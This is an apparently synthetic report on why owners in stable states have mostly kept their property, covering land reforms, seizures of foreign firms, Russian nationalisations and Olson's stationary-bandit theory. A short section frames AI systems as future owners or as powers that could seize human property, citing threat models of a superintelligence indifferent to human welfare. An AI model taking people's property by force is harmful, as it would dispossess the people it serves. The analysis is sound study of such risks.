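# Why most people in stable states have kept their property, and whether the reasons would hold for AI systems

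## What the claim says and what would count against it

Property is secure to the extent that owners can count on keeping it. An owner's title has value because police and courts will enforce it, but a state strong enough to enforce a title is usually strong enough to cancel it. Guive Assadi gives an American example in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska's wealth, excluding what the federal government owns, is roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the US Constitution to withdraw all rights from Alaskans and share that wealth among themselves, but they don't.

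Assadi thinks other Americans leave Alaskans' money alone mainly because they fear their own would be taken next. They also care about Alaskans to some degree, which he accepts as part of the explanation. Neither the law nor Alaskans' ability to defend themselves explains much, since thirty-eight states are enough to ratify an amendment making it legal to take the money, and Alaskans could not win a war against the rest of the country.

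The general claim behind the puzzle is that in stable states, those with the power to take property have rarely taken most of what most people own. The terms "rarely", "most people" and "stable states" all narrow the claim, and a careless reading of "stable states" would leave it with no content.

How rare expropriation looks depends on what one counts. A single decree can take the land of millions, so counting decrees makes expropriation look rare almost everywhere. It is better to count the owners affected and the share of their property they lost. The period matters too. If an owner runs a 1% risk of seizure each year, and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding seizure for fifty years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.61. Roughly four in ten owners would then suffer at least one seizure in an adult lifetime, which few people would call rare.

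"Most people" means more than half of owners, so the claim allows terrible exceptions. Jews were less than 1% of Germany's population in 1933, and the German state went on to take most of what they had, yet most German owners kept their property through the 1930s. The claim also leaves out people whom the law barred from owning anything, above all slaves, because they had nothing to confiscate. It therefore offers little comfort to a small group that others can easily pick out. Alaskans, for example, are roughly one American in 450, and the other states could take everything they own without making the claim false. Assadi's puzzle is why even a small minority is safe, but the claim doesn't cover small minorities, and they are sometimes not safe.

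A stable state would count against the claim if it took more than half the property of more than half its owners without paying for it. Because the claim is only that this happens rarely, one or two such states would not refute it. The claim would be false if such states appeared in every generation or made up a sizeable share of all stable states. Seizures from minorities cannot refute the claim, but they can refute explanations of it, since any explanation that implies every owner is safe has to account for the owners who weren't.

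### Property, power and promises

A property right here means a generally respected or enforced claim to use an asset, earn from it, exclude others from it and sell it. Expropriation means taking an asset from its owner without full compensation, whether the state takes it or lets others take it. Coercive power is the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it. Why an owner kept their property needs explaining only where someone had enough coercive power to take it.

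A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. A finance minister's promise that the government will leave pensions alone becomes credible if a court can strike down a law that breaks it and ministers obey the court, or if the government has to borrow next year from the same people whose pensions it would be taking this year.

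The definition of a property right depends on what people respect, not on what the taker's own courts call property, and a case from Alaska shows why. In 1951 the US Secretary of Agriculture contracted to sell the timber on about 350,000 acres in and near the Tongass National Forest. The Tee-Hit-Tons, a Tlingit clan of sixty to seventy people, claimed the land and sued for compensation. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955). It held that the clan's occupancy was "not a property right" but a kind of permission, which Congress could end without paying because it had never specifically recognised the clan as owner. Three justices dissented because they read an 1884 act as recognising the clan's ownership.

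Under the majority's reasoning, the United States had expropriated nobody. Any government can keep its record free of expropriation by denying that what it took was property, and the financial motive to do so is strong. In an earlier case, government lawyers had warned that if such land required compensation, pending claims would come to $9 billion with interest. Yet the evidence before the court was that Tlingit groups recognised one another's hunting and fishing grounds and carved their claims on totem poles. The clan had no power to sell its land to outsiders, but American law had denied tribes that power since 1823, and it would be odd to let a state remove one part of a right and then cite its absence as proof that no right existed. This report therefore counts the case as expropriation. Australia's High Court ruled the other way on a similar question in March 2025, finding that the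 federal government can owe compensation for native title it took in the Northern Territory before 1975.

### From tax to seizure

A permanent tax can cost an owner as much as a seizure, so the size of the loss doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose a building pays its owner an amount *y* every year for ever, and the interest rate is *r*. The building is worth *y*/*r*. If the state now permanently taxes the income at a rate *t*, the owner's holding is worth (1 − *t*)*y*/*r*. The owner would be left with the same amount if the state took a fraction *t* of the building, so a permanent 50% tax on the rent costs as much as losing half the building.

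Forms of loss differ in who controls the asset afterwards, and in whether the owner is paying under a general rule that was known in advance and that the owner can plan around. The table lists the usual forms from mildest to harshest, with the line between them.

| What the state does | What the owner loses | Expropriation? |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes income, sales or property at general rates | Part of the proceeds, but not the asset or control of it | No (ordinary taxation) |
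| Lets inflation run | Purchasing power of cash and of debts owed to the owner | No |
| Buys the asset compulsorily at full value | The choice of whether to sell | No |
| Buys it compulsorily for less | The difference between value and price | Yes, for the difference |
| Imposes a one-off levy that owners pay in the asset itself | Part of the asset, and the control that goes with it | Yes |
| Seizes the asset and pays nothing | Everything | Yes |

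Inflation can hurt savers more than many confiscations do. When prices rise 10% a year, cash loses half its purchasing power in a little over seven years. The definition of expropriation still excludes inflation because nobody takes the asset from its holder, and because owners of houses and land can come through it largely unharmed. A record of few expropriations therefore does not prove that savers did well.

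The levy is the row people argue about. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed what he called a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies, payable in their own stock. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by American law professors, answered that calling it a tax changes nothing, because the plan would give the government control of property, and control is a large part of ownership. It compared the plan to *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court held that a New York rule requiring a building's owner to give up a small piece of roof for a cable box was a taking. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that defended the plan, pointed out that state shareholdings are common, and that Norway owns 67% of the energy company Equinor and about 54% of the telecommunications company Telenor. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a state can come to own shares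 without anyone losing anything. Norway founded Equinor itself, under the name Statoil, and later sold part of it.

The Sanders levy would be expropriation by the definition above, though someone can accept that and still think it good policy. The cable box would also be expropriation, but it barely counts against the claim that owners keep *most* of what they own. A levy on the shareholders of a few companies would not refute the claim either, because most owners would not pay it.

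### Keeping property out of the definition of stability

If a critic points to a government that took most of its country's farmland, a defender of the claim can reply that a state that does this is not stable. That reply makes the claim true by definition, so no evidence could count against it.

Research on the security of property has run into a similar circularity. Much work on why some countries grow rich relied on ratings of expropriation risk that a commercial guide compiled for foreign investors. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) noted that the ten countries rated least risky in 1984 included the Soviet Union. The Soviet state had nationalised industry more than sixty years before, but it scored well because it was leaving foreign investors alone at the time. Iran's rating improved from 1 to 9 on the guide's ten-point scale between 1982 and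 1997, although Glaeser and colleagues knew of no significant new constraint on its leaders. The ratings reflect a government's recent restraint, so anyone who uses them to measure "good institutions", and then credits those institutions for the restraint, is explaining the restraint by itself. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who take the other side of the debate and used such ratings, conceded in *Unbundling Institutions* that such ratings are "also outcomes themselves".

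Defining stability by political events alone avoids this problem. Here, a stable state is one whose government keeps control of its territory and changes hands without revolution, conquest or civil war. The Center for Systemic Peace publishes data of roughly this kind for 1955 to 2018. The Political Instability Task Force's *Problem Set Codebook*, which describes the data, scores internal wars by the number of rebels, the number of deaths and the share of the country affected by fighting. It scores regime collapses by how far state authority failed.

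This report makes one change to the task force's definition of instability by leaving out genocide. Governments that murder a minority generally rob it too, so excluding those states would remove some of the worst seizures from the record.

Whether a state counts as stable should also depend on its condition in the years before a seizure began, because the seizure itself can provoke a revolt that makes the state unstable. Russia under War Communism, the Bolshevik programme of nationalisation and grain requisition of 1918 to 1921, falls outside the claim because the country was fighting a civil war. Stalin's collectivisation of farming from 1929 is a real counterexample, which a looser definition of stability would have hidden. The party had by then governed for most of a decade without civil war, and it took the livestock, tools and fields of most of the peasantry, who were the bulk of the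 population.

### Five explanations and the question to put to them

Five main reasons might explain why takings on that scale have been rare. Rulers who expect to stay in power can collect more over the years by taxing a productive population than by seizing its property once. People who might join in a seizure hold back because they could be the next target. Courts, legislatures and police can make a government's promise to respect property hard to break. Owners, or armed people whose support rulers need, may be able to make rulers lose more from a seizure than they gain. Where majorities rule, most voters may own property or expect to gain more from growth and taxation than from confiscation.

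All five can operate at once, and they look alike from outside. Glaeser and colleagues compare the two Koreas between the end of the Korean War and 1980, when both were dictatorships. On a seven-point scale of constraints on the executive, the North averaged 1.71 and the South 2.16 over roughly those years, so neither country's rulers were much constrained. The South's dictators chose to protect private property, while the North's chose socialism. An owner in Seoul was fairly secure, but on this reading only as long as the rulers found it worthwhile to protect property, and nobody could have known that from the number of confiscations.

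So we need to ask what must be true of the owner, the taker and the asset for each explanation to work. Daniel Filan in effect asked this about Alaska when he interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast episode on AI property rights. Alaskans own guns and would put up some fight. They do useful work, and would do less of it if others took the proceeds. Other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, so they can easily think "it could be me". Filan doubted that owners would have much protection if none of these three things were true of them.

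The reasons not to seize property also depend on the taker and the asset. A ruler who expects to lose office next month has little reason to protect next year's tax revenue, and a ruler with no rivals or partners has nobody to alarm by seizing property. An oil well will keep producing for a new owner who can hire engineers, but a software firm's staff can quit.

### AI as owner and AI as holder of power

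The claim raises two separate questions about AI. One is whether people and states would respect property owned by AI systems, which would be in the position of the Alaskans. The other is whether AI systems with coercive power, which would be in the position of the other forty-nine states, would leave people's property alone.

People disagree about whether AI systems should own property and whether human ownership would survive if AI systems became more powerful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that people and AI systems both gain more from trade than from conflict. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give AI systems inalienable ownership of the computers they need and of their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell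 and Patel consider how wealth will be distributed among people once machines do all the work, which assumes that people's property titles will last. *On Owning Galaxies* replies that these titles rest on force and will lapse when AI systems have more of it.

Assadi's proposal combines the two questions, since he would give AI systems property so that they have a reason to respect everyone else's. The proposal could fail if people did not honour the AI systems' property, or if the AI systems found a way to protect their own property while taking ours. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers only cases where AI takes property from people, and assumes an AI far stronger than humanity that gives human welfare no weight. In his model, people fare worst only if they cannot punish the AI, cannot leave for a rival AI, and face an AI that cares little about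 the future.

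## How often people have lost their property

Nobody has a full record of who has lost property. Researchers have mostly counted land reforms and seizures of foreign companies, because statutes and newspapers record both. They were not asking whether most owners in stable states kept most of what they owned, so their figures need some further analysis before they can be used to test that claim.

### Counting land reforms

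*The political economy of land reform enactments* (Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu, 2019) records 372 major land reforms in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010. If all 165 countries had existed for all 111 years, the average country would have had a major reform in about 2.0% of those years (372 / (165 × 111)). If the years were also independent of one another, a typical country would have about a 64% chance of at least one major land reform in fifty years (1 − 0.98^50).

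That figure is unreliable. It may be too low because there were fewer country-years than the calculation assumes, since most African states and many Asian ones were colonies until after 1945. If the average country was independent for only 70 of the 111 years, the rate rises to 3.2% a year and the fifty-year risk to about 80%. But the figure may also be too high, because many land reforms took nothing from anyone. Governments have used the term "land reform" for giving titles to people who already farmed the land, capping rents and handing out public land.

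*Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World* (Bagnall 2025), a doctoral thesis, partly fixes both problems. It covers 101 former colonies from 1945 to 2020. Some of them did not yet exist in 1945, so the total is 6,170 country-years rather than 7,676. Bagnall found 123 reforms, which is again 2.0% a year. He classed 86 of them as market-oriented, meaning that owners sold voluntarily or received compensation, or that the state issued titles. The other 37 involved uncompensated expropriation or collectivisation. Reforms of this second kind happened at a rate of 0.6% a year, which gives a country about a 26% chance of at least one in fifty years.

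The lower figure is probably too low, because expropriation here includes paying an owner less than full value. Bagnall groups South Korea's reform with the market-oriented ones, but landlords there received government bonds worth one and a half years' harvest, far less than good farmland normally sells for. Inflation during the Korean War then destroyed most of the bonds' value. These countries therefore began taking land without full payment at a rate of between 0.6% and 2.0% a year.

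The years weren't independent either. Bagnall finds one wave of reform in the 1960s and 1970s, when most of the uncompensated seizures took place, and another in the 1990s, so a landowner's risk depended heavily on which decades they lived through. Reforms reached more countries than chance would predict. At 2% a year over an average of 61 years per country, about 29% of the countries should have had no reform, but only 18 of the 101 had none. Some countries redistributed land more than once, often enough for Mitra, Shifa and colleagues (2026) to estimate, in *Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and Structural Change*, that each further round makes the loss of farm output worse.

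### From countries to people

All of these rates are for countries, but the claim is about owners, and the rate for owners can be enormously different. Michael Albertus's *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* studies all of the roughly 15,000 land expropriations that Peru's military government carried out between 1968 and 1980. Peru had about 13.5 million people in 1972. If each expropriation hit a different family of five, together they affected 75,000 people, or one Peruvian in 180. A dataset of countries correctly records Peru as a place where the state seized land on a large scale, even though nearly everyone there lost no land to it.

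Counting people can also make the record look much worse. In 1955 and 1956 China's government moved most farming households into collectives that paid them nothing for their land. About 470 million people lived in those households, roughly a sixth of the world's population. The civil war had ended several years earlier, so China counts as a stable state. China's collectivisation is only one or two entries in a list of several hundred land reforms, but together with Soviet collectivisation it probably accounts for most of the owners who lost land to a stable state in the twentieth century.

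Two such states are too few to refute the claim, but the chance that a randomly chosen person lost their land is much less reassuring.

### Seizures of foreign companies

Stephen Kobrin began the longest count of seizures of foreign companies, covering 1960 to 1976. Michael Minor extended it to 1992 and Christopher Hajzler to 2006. In *Covert Confiscation*, Esberg and Perlman (2021) merged the three datasets and counted 628 acts of expropriation in 89 developing countries. An "act" means forcing out any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year, so taking a single sugar mill counts the same as taking forty banks.

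Seizures peaked between 1970 and 1980 and then fell. Johnston, Janz and Mahdavi (2015) recall in *How Taking from Foreigners Affects Domestic Human Rights* that some scholars expected them to stop altogether. Instead, the number began to rise again in the mid-1990s, though not to the level of the 1970s. Esberg and Perlman mention three possible reasons for the fall: governments had already taken everything there was to take, they were disappointed with what the seizures had achieved, or they had come to want more foreign investment. If the first reason explains part of the fall, that part isn't evidence that governments had become more respectful of property, and a quiet decade after a wave of nationalisation doesn't mean that the remaining owners are safe. A proper rate would divide seizures by the number of firms still exposed to them, not by the number of countries.

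Bucheli and Decker, in *Expropriations of foreign property and political alliances*, report that 90% of the seizures in the 1960s and 1970s targeted particular firms or industries. Oil, mining and agriculture made up around 40% of the total, manufacturing 27%, finance 12% and trade 5%. In the later data, mining and petroleum firms were the most exposed, and seizures tended to follow mineral prices. A mine can't be moved abroad, and it can keep producing under a new owner.

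The 89 countries include only those that seized something, so their 628 acts don't give a base rate for countries in general. Over 47 years, the 89 countries make 4,183 country-years, which would put the rate at 15% a year, but this leaves out every developing country that took nothing and all the rich ones. A survey of executives at multinational companies gives a rate closer to what an owner would want to know. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2012 report by the World Bank's political-risk insurer in which 9% of the executives said they had experienced an expropriation in the previous three years. That is about 3% a year, if executives at the same firm weren't reporting the same event.

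Kobrin and his successors also missed some seizures, because they relied on newspapers, business periodicals and US State Department reports, and governments can seize property quietly. They may threaten a company until it sells at a low price, force it to accept a worse contract, or let someone else seize its property. In 2003, twenty-five policemen took over the offices of an American telephone operator in Côte d'Ivoire, and the government replied that it had never expropriated a foreign company. Esberg and Perlman call these methods covert, and covert acts make up 45.5% of the acts whose type is known. The true share is probably higher, because newspapers are most likely to miss covert seizures.

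### Democracies and dictatorships

Two of the main findings about who takes land seem to contradict each other. Bhattacharya and colleagues find that countries moving to democracy are more likely to adopt land reform that favours the poor. Albertus, using worldwide data since 1900, finds that land redistribution is more common under dictatorship.

The two findings partly measure different things. Bhattacharya and colleagues count reforms enacted, while Albertus, in an early draft of *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, counts hectares of private land expropriated. He put the total at roughly 140 million between 1951 and 1990, with the heaviest redistribution under military rule. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) gives his later, lower figure of 128 million hectares for 1930 to 2008, about the area of Peru. A junta that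 passed one law taking ten million hectares would have enacted fewer reforms than a democracy that passed three laws taking 10,000 hectares each, but it would have taken more than 300 times as much land.

The studies also compare different moments. A new democracy may pass a land reform in its first few years and then leave landowners alone for forty. Reform would then be linked to democratic *transitions* even if democracies did not take more land than autocracies overall. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that transitions to autocracy also raise the likelihood of pro-poor land reform. This result is less secure because it appears mainly when they use instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate the effect of transitions by using some outside influence on them. If it holds, landowners may be most at risk of losing land just after a change of regime, whether to democracy or to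 autocracy.

Compensation probably matters most to owners. Bagnall finds that democracies tended to choose reforms that paid for the land, and that seizure without payment was concentrated in authoritarian states. Of the 24 countries that became democracies for the first time between 1974 and 2000, 17 had carried out a market-oriented reform. This fits Albertus's dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, which finds that large-scale redistribution is harder where institutions constrain rulers more. Bagnall's evidence is correlational, and his statistical models of how reform affects a regime gave no significant results, so it can't show that democracy caused the better terms for owners.

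Dictatorships also vary more than democracies do. The 18 countries in Bagnall's data that never reformed landholding were disproportionately authoritarian. So landowners did worst under some dictators and best under others, which an average across dictatorships would not show.

Counting only nationalisations also makes legislatures seem to protect foreign investors better than they do. Esberg and Perlman find that constrained governments carry out fewer open nationalisations but are nearly as likely as others to use covert methods. In 2012 Kyrgyzstan's parliament blocked an attempt to nationalise a Canadian-owned gold mine, then let a commission work on changing the mine's contract in the government's favour.

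### People who had little to take

Owners are the right group for measuring how secure property is, but they don't represent the whole population well. A great many people owned little or nothing for most of the period these datasets cover, and even more so before it.

In 1860 about one person in eight in the United States was a slave. The law treated slaves as property, so the property rights that were secure in the South included the right to own people. Abolition took that property from slaveholders without paying most of them, but it came through a civil war and so falls outside the claim about stable states.

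Married women in England and in countries that adopted its common law lived under coverture, the rule that a wife's legal identity merged with her husband's. When a woman married, her money and movable goods became her husband's, and he gained control of any land she had. Rich families could avoid this by putting property in trust for a daughter. Other wives in England gained the right to keep their own property only through the Married Women's Property Acts of 1870 and 1882. It is hard to say whether coverture counts as expropriation. A woman could foresee the rule and could, in principle, stay single. But the state let one person take another's property without paying, which fits the definition. If coverture counts, Victorian England, a standard example of a country where property was safe, took a large part of what many of its women owned.

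Settlers and colonial armies took much of colonised peoples' land by conquest, which the definition of a stable state excludes. Stable colonial governments then protected the new owners' titles, and their records look good only because the count starts after the land was taken. In South Africa, the Natives Land Act of 1913 set aside about 7% of the land for Africans, who were two-thirds of the population, and barred them from buying most of the rest.

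Other people were legally free to own property but had hardly any. Just before the First World War, the richest tenth of people in Britain held roughly nine-tenths of its private wealth. A government could have confiscated nearly all of this wealth without taking much from the median Briton. Until around 1970, most British households did not own their homes.

Together, these groups were probably a majority of the world's adults in 1900, so the earlier evidence that "most people" kept their property covers only a minority. Most households have had a home or a pension worth taking only since the middle of the twentieth century, and mainly in richer countries. That gives perhaps three generations of evidence about what states do when property ownership is widespread.

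### Seizures from 2022 to 2026

Russia is the main recent case of people losing property in a stable state. It counts as stable here because its government has kept control at home while fighting a war abroad. Ukrainians in occupied territory have also lost homes and businesses, but the claim doesn't cover conquest. In Russia, prosecutors usually file a lawsuit alleging that someone acquired a company illegally, through corruption or in the privatisations of the 1990s, or that foreigners control a strategic firm. A court then hands the company to the state.

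In September 2023, Vladimir Putin was still telling businesses that he did not plan to reverse the privatisations. By mid-June 2024, prosecutors had asked courts to nationalise more than 220 private companies, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The vampire state* (2024). Reuters' *Russian state has claimed assets worth $28.7 billion, prosecutor says* (2025) gives an official total of claimed assets of 2.4 trillion roubles in March 2025. By then, courts had ordered the transfer to the state of Moscow's Domodedovo airport, a leading grain trader, and a zinc and lead producer. A year later, a new Prosecutor General put the total at more than four trillion roubles, according to FakeOff's *Who Will Own Russia After War*.

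Other totals differ. The Russian law firm NSP estimated about 3.9 trillion roubles by June 2025, well above the official figure of three months earlier. *In russia, the Scale of Nationalization in 2025 Broke All Records* (2026), by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, gives 4.3 trillion by the end of 2025, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has a motive to make the Russian economy look lawless. Nobody can settle which total is right because Russia keeps no central register of nationalised assets and courts hear some of the cases behind closed doors, according to *Putin’s elite divides the spoils in Russia* by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

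The campaign has continued through 2026. The state seized another 980 billion roubles of private assets between January and August, by NSP's count (The Moscow Times, *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей*, 2026). In July a court took Transbunker, the country's largest supplier of marine fuel (The Moscow Times, *Russia Seizes Assets of Major Marine Fuel Supplier Transbunker*, 2026). On 1 December the state corporation Rostec backed a suit to nationalise a maker of military radios whose owner had fled to the United States (CNews, *«Ростех» поддержал национализацию производителя военных средств связи. Их владелец сбежал в США*, 2026).

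Some of this property may have been the proceeds of bribes, and taking back stolen goods isn't expropriation. But many of the owners had held their companies for decades while the state taxed them and enforced their contracts, which is good evidence that others recognized their ownership. Heirs can lose their property too. Meduza's *Inherited property from a corrupt official in Russia* (2026) quotes the Prosecutor General calling seizure from heirs "fully consistent with the spirit of the law and with justice".

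Owning an airport in Russia has become risky, but four trillion roubles is about 2% of what the country produces in a year, and most Russians still have their flats. Russia is therefore still consistent with the claim that most people in stable states have kept their property.

Outside Russia, some seizures have looked more like those of the 1970s. In June 2025 Niger's military government announced it was nationalising Somaïr, a uranium mine majority-owned by the French state company Orano.

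### Choosing whom to compare

To turn this record into a probability, we must first choose a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the new one. One such class is Russia's richest owners. *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that 30 of the 311 Russians on the Forbes list of billionaires faced nationalisation, attempted nationalisation or a forced sale between 2014 and 2025. The table compares that figure with the earlier ones. To put the rows on one scale, the last column assumes that the yearly rate stays constant and that years are independent, though neither is true.

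| Who is at risk | What counts as a loss | Chance per year | Chance over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country, 1900–2010 | Any major land reform | 2.0% | 64% |
| A former colony, 1945–2020 | Uncompensated seizure of land, or collectivisation | 0.6% | 26% |
| A multinational's executive, in a 2012 report | Experience of an expropriation | 3.1% | 79% |
| A Russian billionaire, 2014–2025 | Seizure, attempted seizure or forced sale | 0.8% | 34% |
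| A Peruvian family, 1968–1980 | Expropriation of its land | 0.05% | 2% |

The fifty-year figures run from 2% to 79%, and none of them is a general rate of expropriation. They differ partly because of what counts as a loss (the billionaires' figure includes failed attempts), but more because they cover different groups of people. Peru's military government was after large estates, so the figure for an average Peruvian family would have greatly understated the risk to an estate owner. The billionaires' figure would be an equally poor guide to the risk for a Russian pensioner with a flat.

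A narrower class contains fewer cases, and with enough narrowing any owner becomes unique, so narrowing doesn't always help. The owners in a good class share the features that led governments to take property or leave it alone. The counts can suggest some of those features, such as being foreign or owning a mine, but choosing between them requires an explanation of why governments held back.

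## Why rulers tax owners instead of taking everything

The economist Mancur Olson (1993) recalls in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* how he came to see that a lasting ruler gains more by taxing people than by robbing them. He was reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. The warlords taxed their subjects heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. Feng also used his army against bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson at first, because a warlord robs the same people continually, whereas roving bandits soon leave.

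A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit will take it. People who expect such raids produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who holds a territory, whom Olson calls a stationary bandit, gets a share of whatever his subjects produce next year. So he takes only part of their income, which leaves them a reason to work and save, and he stops anyone else from robbing or killing them. Olson says such a ruler has an encompassing interest, a stake in the territory's total output so large that he loses by damaging it.

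In Olson's theory, the ruler is still a thief, a "stationary bandit" who takes as much as he can without reducing what he can take later. The theory assumes little kindness on his part, and Olson likens him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

### How high the tax goes

Suppose a territory produces 100 a year untaxed, but taxing income at a rate *t* reduces output to 100(1 − *t*) because people work and invest less. The ruler then collects 100*t*(1 − *t*). A tax of 25% brings in 18.75, a tax of 50% brings in 25, a tax of 75% brings in 18.75, and a tax of 100% brings in nothing. An autocrat who wants the most revenue therefore picks 50%. The territory then produces 50, and his subjects keep 25.

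A ruling majority takes less, because its members also earn incomes of their own, which the tax shrinks. Let *F* be the majority's share of market income. If it taxes everyone and pays itself all the revenue, it receives that revenue plus its share of what people keep after tax:

100[*t*(1 − *t*) + *F*(1 − *t*)²]

This total is highest when *t* = (1 − 2*F*) / (2(1 − *F*)), or when *t* = 0 if *F* is more than a half.

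| Who rules | Share of market income (*F*) | Tax rate it picks | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autocrat | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| A poor majority | 1/5 | 37.5% | 62.5 |
| A better-off majority | 1/3 | 25% | 75 |
| A majority earning half or more | 1/2 or above | 0 | 100 |

The last row shows zero because a majority that earns half of all income gains nothing by introducing a tax. A 1% tax would raise about 1, and the majority would pay half of that itself, so it would gain 0.5 from everyone else. But output would also fall by 1, and the majority would bear half of that loss, which cancels the gain. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved more generally that a majority that earns market income always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and that one that earns a large enough share, which they call "super-encompassing", redistributes nothing.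 The tax rates in the table cover only what rulers take for themselves, not taxes that pay for roads or police.

Small groups with political influence do much more damage. Olson calculates that a group will keep redistributing income to itself until the last dollar it gains costs the country one dollar divided by the group's share of national income. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it would stop only when each extra dollar cost the country at least $100. Whether a democracy has an encompassing interest therefore depends on who decides its policies.

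The economist Eli Dourado thinks the prediction about majorities is false. Comparing 162 countries in *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado estimated that in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5% of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5%. The democratic figure isn't much of a problem, since much of that money pays for things like schools and roads. Even a majority that spent it all on itself could want such a rate if it earned only a fifth of market income. The autocratic figure is harder to explain, because it is about half the 50% that the example predicts. Some autocrats may be unable to collect more, or may take wealth in ways that don't appear in a budget, but 50% is still a poor forecast of what real dictators charge in taxes.

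It also depends on the assumption that output falls linearly as the tax rises. If output is instead 100(1 − *t*)^*a*, where a smaller *a* means that output responds less to the tax, the autocrat's best rate is 1/(1 + *a*). That is 50% when *a* is 1, 80% when *a* is 1/4 and 91% when *a* is 1/10. If output didn't respond at all, he would take everything. So Olson's ruler spares owners only to the extent that taking more would reduce what they produce.

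### Rulers with little time left

Suppose the autocrat has announced his 50% tax and his subjects have brought in a harvest of 50. He can keep his word and take 25, or break it and take all 50. If he takes everything and nobody plants again, he gains an extra 25 now and loses 25 every year afterwards. A ruler who expects at least two more harvests after this one does better by keeping his word.

Durable property is much harder to protect in this way, because a ruler who seizes it gets many years' income at once. A building worth 100 might yield 5 a year in tax. A ruler with five years left in power would collect at most 25 in tax, so he gains by seizing the building. A perfectly secure ruler who discounts the future at 4% a year values the tax, collected forever, at 5/0.04 = 125, so he leaves the building alone.

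Taxing is the better choice only for a very secure ruler, though. At the same 4%, a ruler needs to expect about 41 more years in office before the tax is worth 100. A 1% chance of losing power each year reduces the value of the endless stream of tax from 125 to 99, which makes seizure the better choice. Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, calculated from data for 1948 to 1982 that an autocrat had a 32% chance of facing a coup attempt in his first year and a 20% chance in his second. The risk fell below 10% in most years after the sixth. Not every attempt succeeds, but few dictators can have thought their yearly risk of losing power was under 1%.

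Most dictators haven't seized almost every building, though by this arithmetic almost all of them should. One reason is that a ruler can rarely sell a seized building for its full value, because buyers have just seen its last owner lose it. If they would pay only 30, a ruler who expected a little over seven more years in power would do better to keep taxing the building. The other reason is that a seizure discourages people from building more, so the ruler loses tax on future buildings as well as on the one he took.

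A ruler who expects a short reign can't reassure his subjects by promising not to seize their property. Olson points out that an autocrat can overrule any judge in the country, so nobody can hold him to his word. His subjects know this and invest less, which leaves him with less future tax to lose and makes seizure more tempting. Olson thinks this is why subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". A king who cares about his heirs' revenue also plans beyond his own lifetime, which Olson thinks is why hereditary succession was so common even though a king's son is rarely the best person for the job.

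Clague and colleagues tested the argument by asking whether property is safer under autocrats who have ruled for longer. One of their measures is the share of a country's money that people keep in banks, since people who fear that a bank or a ruler will take their deposits prefer to hold cash. This is a better measure than investors' ratings of political risk because it reflects what people do with their own savings. They found that property and contract rights improved with an autocrat's time in power. They also found a strong correlation between these rights and the age of a democracy, even though elected leaders change. They attribute this to the courts and laws that a lasting democracy needs.

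Causation could also run the other way, because rulers who respect property may last longer if their economies do better. Clague and colleagues argue that this bias is more likely to hide the effect than to create it, because an insecure dictator can use confiscated wealth to pay his army and survive. Polishchuk (2015), in *Ruling elites' rotation and asset ownership*, reports that tests have given mixed results, and that one study associates lower turnover of governments with less secure property. Averages over long-lived regimes may hide differences between kinds of regime. *Property rights in dictatorships* finds that monarchies protect property better than military or party dictatorships do, and relatively well even compared with democracies. It attributes this to hereditary succession, as Olson would.

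The best evidence comes from eastern Congo, where a group of rulers suddenly could no longer expect to keep taxing the same villagers. In 2009 the Congolese army drove a rebel group, the FDLR, out of villages the rebels had been taxing. The rebels retreated into the surrounding forest, and the army was too weak to protect the villages. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, found that the rebels then began to plunder the people they used to tax. In each targeted village, the yearly chance of plundering rose by 10 percentage points, of kidnapping by 24 and of rape by 18. The attacks went on for four to five years.

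The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were stationed and used informants to find out which villages had wealth, which suggests that revenge was not their main motive. A villager explained that armed men who don't control a place for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save". The operation also took away the rebels' regular income, so some of the raids may reflect need. That still fits the theory reasonably well, since that income had made restraint worthwhile.

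The reverse also happened in eastern Congo, where armed groups settled down when the value of what people produced rose. In 2000 the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, jumped from $90 to $650 a kilogram, according to VoxEU's *On the origins of the state*. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, found that armed groups responded by settling at coltan mines, where they taxed output and protected the miners. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for it rose, they settled in and taxed the villages where miners spent their earnings. Having a stationary bandit made villagers better off. None of this happened in a stable state, but it shows armed groups switching between taxing and plundering as the rewards changed.

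### Oil fields

Oil companies spend heavily before a field produces anything. Once they have drilled the wells, a government can seize the field without persuading anyone to spend that money again. An oil field's output therefore depends less on its owner's continued effort than a farm's or a workshop's does, so its owner is likely to be less safe from seizure.

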